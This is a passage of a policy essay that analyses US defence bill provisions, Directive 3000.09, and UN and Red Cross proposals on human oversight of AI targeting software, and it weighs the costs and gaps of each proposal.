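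The main provision, section 1647, covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This means they understand the operational context, can intervene or stop the system, and can ensure that its use is lawful. The Pentagon would also sort systems into two tiers by risk and set the level of human judgement each requires.

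The power to stop the system would add little for the 1,000 nominations, because a person already has to approve every target. Requiring records of target selection data and logic would probably matter more. If those records included the date of the information behind each nomination, an investigator could quickly find every other target based on equally old information.

Section 1647 would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require tests in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's operational test office would oversee much of that testing, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Last year's NDAA told the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The testers could build on that framework.

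Section 1653, which is less detailed, would require the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. The Senate version also adopts Slotkin's three prohibitions, which cover AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. It drops her waiver, which makes the autonomous weapons ban stronger, but that ban still wouldn't cover software whose recommendations a person approves.

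The House passed its version on 22 July. Section 1502, championed by Representative Sara Jacobs, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, an incident would include any case where an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably cause it. Contractors as well as military personnel could report incidents, so a contractor's engineer working beside a targeting cell could file a report.

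This definition seems better suited to targeting than one based on system failure. It would arguably cover a wrong nomination that a reviewer caught in time. It might also cover software that works as designed but repeats an old database entry, as Maven reportedly did with the school. Officials could leave such a case out of a repository of failures by arguing that the software hadn't failed.

Section 1524, also from Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House text lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. The revised policy would have to cover human responsibility, audits, testing, training and people's ability to intervene.

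This would close the directive's largest gap for Maven. But the Pentagon would write the detailed requirements itself, and it could produce a directive that covered all 1,000 nominations but still required only "appropriate" judgement on each. The staff might then not have to do anything differently.

The full Senate doesn't seem to have passed its own version. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a 50–46 vote on 14 July in favour of taking up the bill, ten short of the 60 needed. Negotiators worked from the House's version and the Senate committee's version, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

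It is still unconfirmed which of the four AI sections survived. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) mainly covers aircraft, munitions and money. The House's copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a pilot programme on securing data for AI systems, but the programme does not directly concern checking targets. Section numbers often change in negotiations, so a missing "section 1647" on AI would not show that its rules had been dropped.

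There were reasons to doubt that all four would survive. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House as generally friendlier to industry and the Senate as more rigid at times, so the Senate's detailed rules may have met resistance. In late October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits. The president signed last year's bill on 18 December, so the outcome may be known soon.

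### Competing plans for Directive 3000.09

The White House also wants to change this directive, but to speed up the deployment of AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that President Trump's memorandum of 5 June told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum ordered an updated directive, due in early September, but there is no public sign of it. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails.

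The two plans could end up in one document that covers more software but restricts each kind less. Kelly's amendment to the Senate bill is meant to prevent some of that loosening by writing the directive's requirement for human judgement into law, where the Pentagon couldn't remove it. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists a weaker check that Congress already has, a requirement in last year's law to report waivers of the directive. Congress learns from these reports when officials set the policy aside in a particular case, but if officials loosen the policy itself, they will have fewer waivers to report.

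Another problem is that people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. Section 1524 partly avoids the problem by naming tasks such as target development, so a lawyer could apply the policy to Maven without first deciding whether Maven is a weapon.

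### The case against new rules

Spending ten more minutes checking each of 1,000 target nominations would take 167 hours, or about 14 extra people on 12-hour shifts. A headquarters without those people would attack fewer targets or attack them later, and a rocket truck that it would have destroyed might fire first. Rules that slow a force down can therefore lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths if the rockets are aimed at a town.

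This argument is much weaker for a fixed building than for a mobile launcher, and it hardly applies to training, testing and automatic records, which add little or no time to the decision. Speed also creates risks. Technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blamed the Minab strike on people who failed to update a database and on others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

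Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work, and that a smaller staff loses this. AI may take the same factors into account, but Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. If he is right, some of the time that new rules would add for checks is time that larger staffs already spent checking informally.

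The rules may also become outdated. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight" but worries that Congress and the Pentagon will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. For example, a law requiring two analysts to confirm every vehicle label might be sensible while the software is worse than people at recognising tanks, but wasteful once it is better.

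Bender's worry is a good reason to write rules about results. As software improves, it becomes easier to meet a requirement to match a trained person's error rate, but not a requirement to use two analysts. Congress also isn't necessarily slower than the Pentagon, since it passes a defence bill every year, while the current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023, before the military connected language models to Maven.

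The remaining objection is that American law doesn't bind America's adversaries. If China or Russia lets software choose targets with little review, its forces might strike while American officers are still reviewing theirs. In a war between large forces hunting each other's launchers, a delay of minutes could matter a great deal.

But speed helps only if the targets are right. If a staff mistakes a flour store for a rocket launcher, the strike uses up a missile and leaves the launcher intact. An enemy who knows that the staff barely checks its software also has a strong reason to build decoys. The United States already accepts the limits of the law of war when its enemies ignore them. The objection therefore supports exceptions for urgent attacks, but gives little reason to oppose testing the software or keeping records.

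### The United Nations and the Red Cross

An international agreement would answer part of the objection about adversaries, but governments are a long way from one. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, and it is broad enough to include decision support. But it isn't binding, and it sets out no procedure for checking a target.

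The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them in 2025. Late that year, a second resolution provided for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The talks may eventually produce common standards, but they do not yet require any headquarters to handle nominations differently.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, has since 2021 made a more specific call for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general together urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. These proposals also would not cover a headquarters where people approve each target.

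The Red Cross wants AI decision-support tools to inform human judgement without replacing it, and wants users to be able to question their output. It has also argued for keeping decisions at a human speed. This comes closer than the Senate bills to addressing the problem of a staff with 1,000 nominations and 20 reviewers, because a commander who accepted it might have to approve fewer targets. The commander would still decide what speed is acceptable.

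### What no proposal sets

None of the American or international proposals sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of nominations per reviewer or a limit on the age of the evidence. A headquarters could apparently comply with section 1647 while the same 20 people reviewed 5,000 nominations a day, spending under three minutes on each. Just Security asks lawmakers to consider how faster campaigns can include meaningful safeguards, but acknowledges that the military tends to resist limits on pace or scale.

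A fixed minimum time for checking each target would be a crude rule, because some targets need far less checking than others and staff could leave a folder open without reading it. A limit on the age of evidence would be easier to enforce. Congress could require staff to look at a recent image before any attack on a building, and let commanders skip this step for urgent attacks if they record why. This would also address the error at Minab more directly than most current proposals do.

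Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of a system's likely effect on civilians before the military uses it, or a review of AI's role after a strike kills civilians. Kelly's bill would make a civilian harm office permanent by law but doesn't connect the office to the AI provisions. The bills also don't settle what conditions should apply when the United States gives targeting software to an ally, whose staff might have none of the required training.

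The lack of a duty to publish may be the easiest gap to fill. Reports to Congress can stay classified, and the Pentagon can keep an incident repository internal. Lawmakers could require the military to publish each year the share of approved targets that later proved to be wrong and the number of strikes it examined to calculate that share, since a low rate may only mean that it investigated few strikes.
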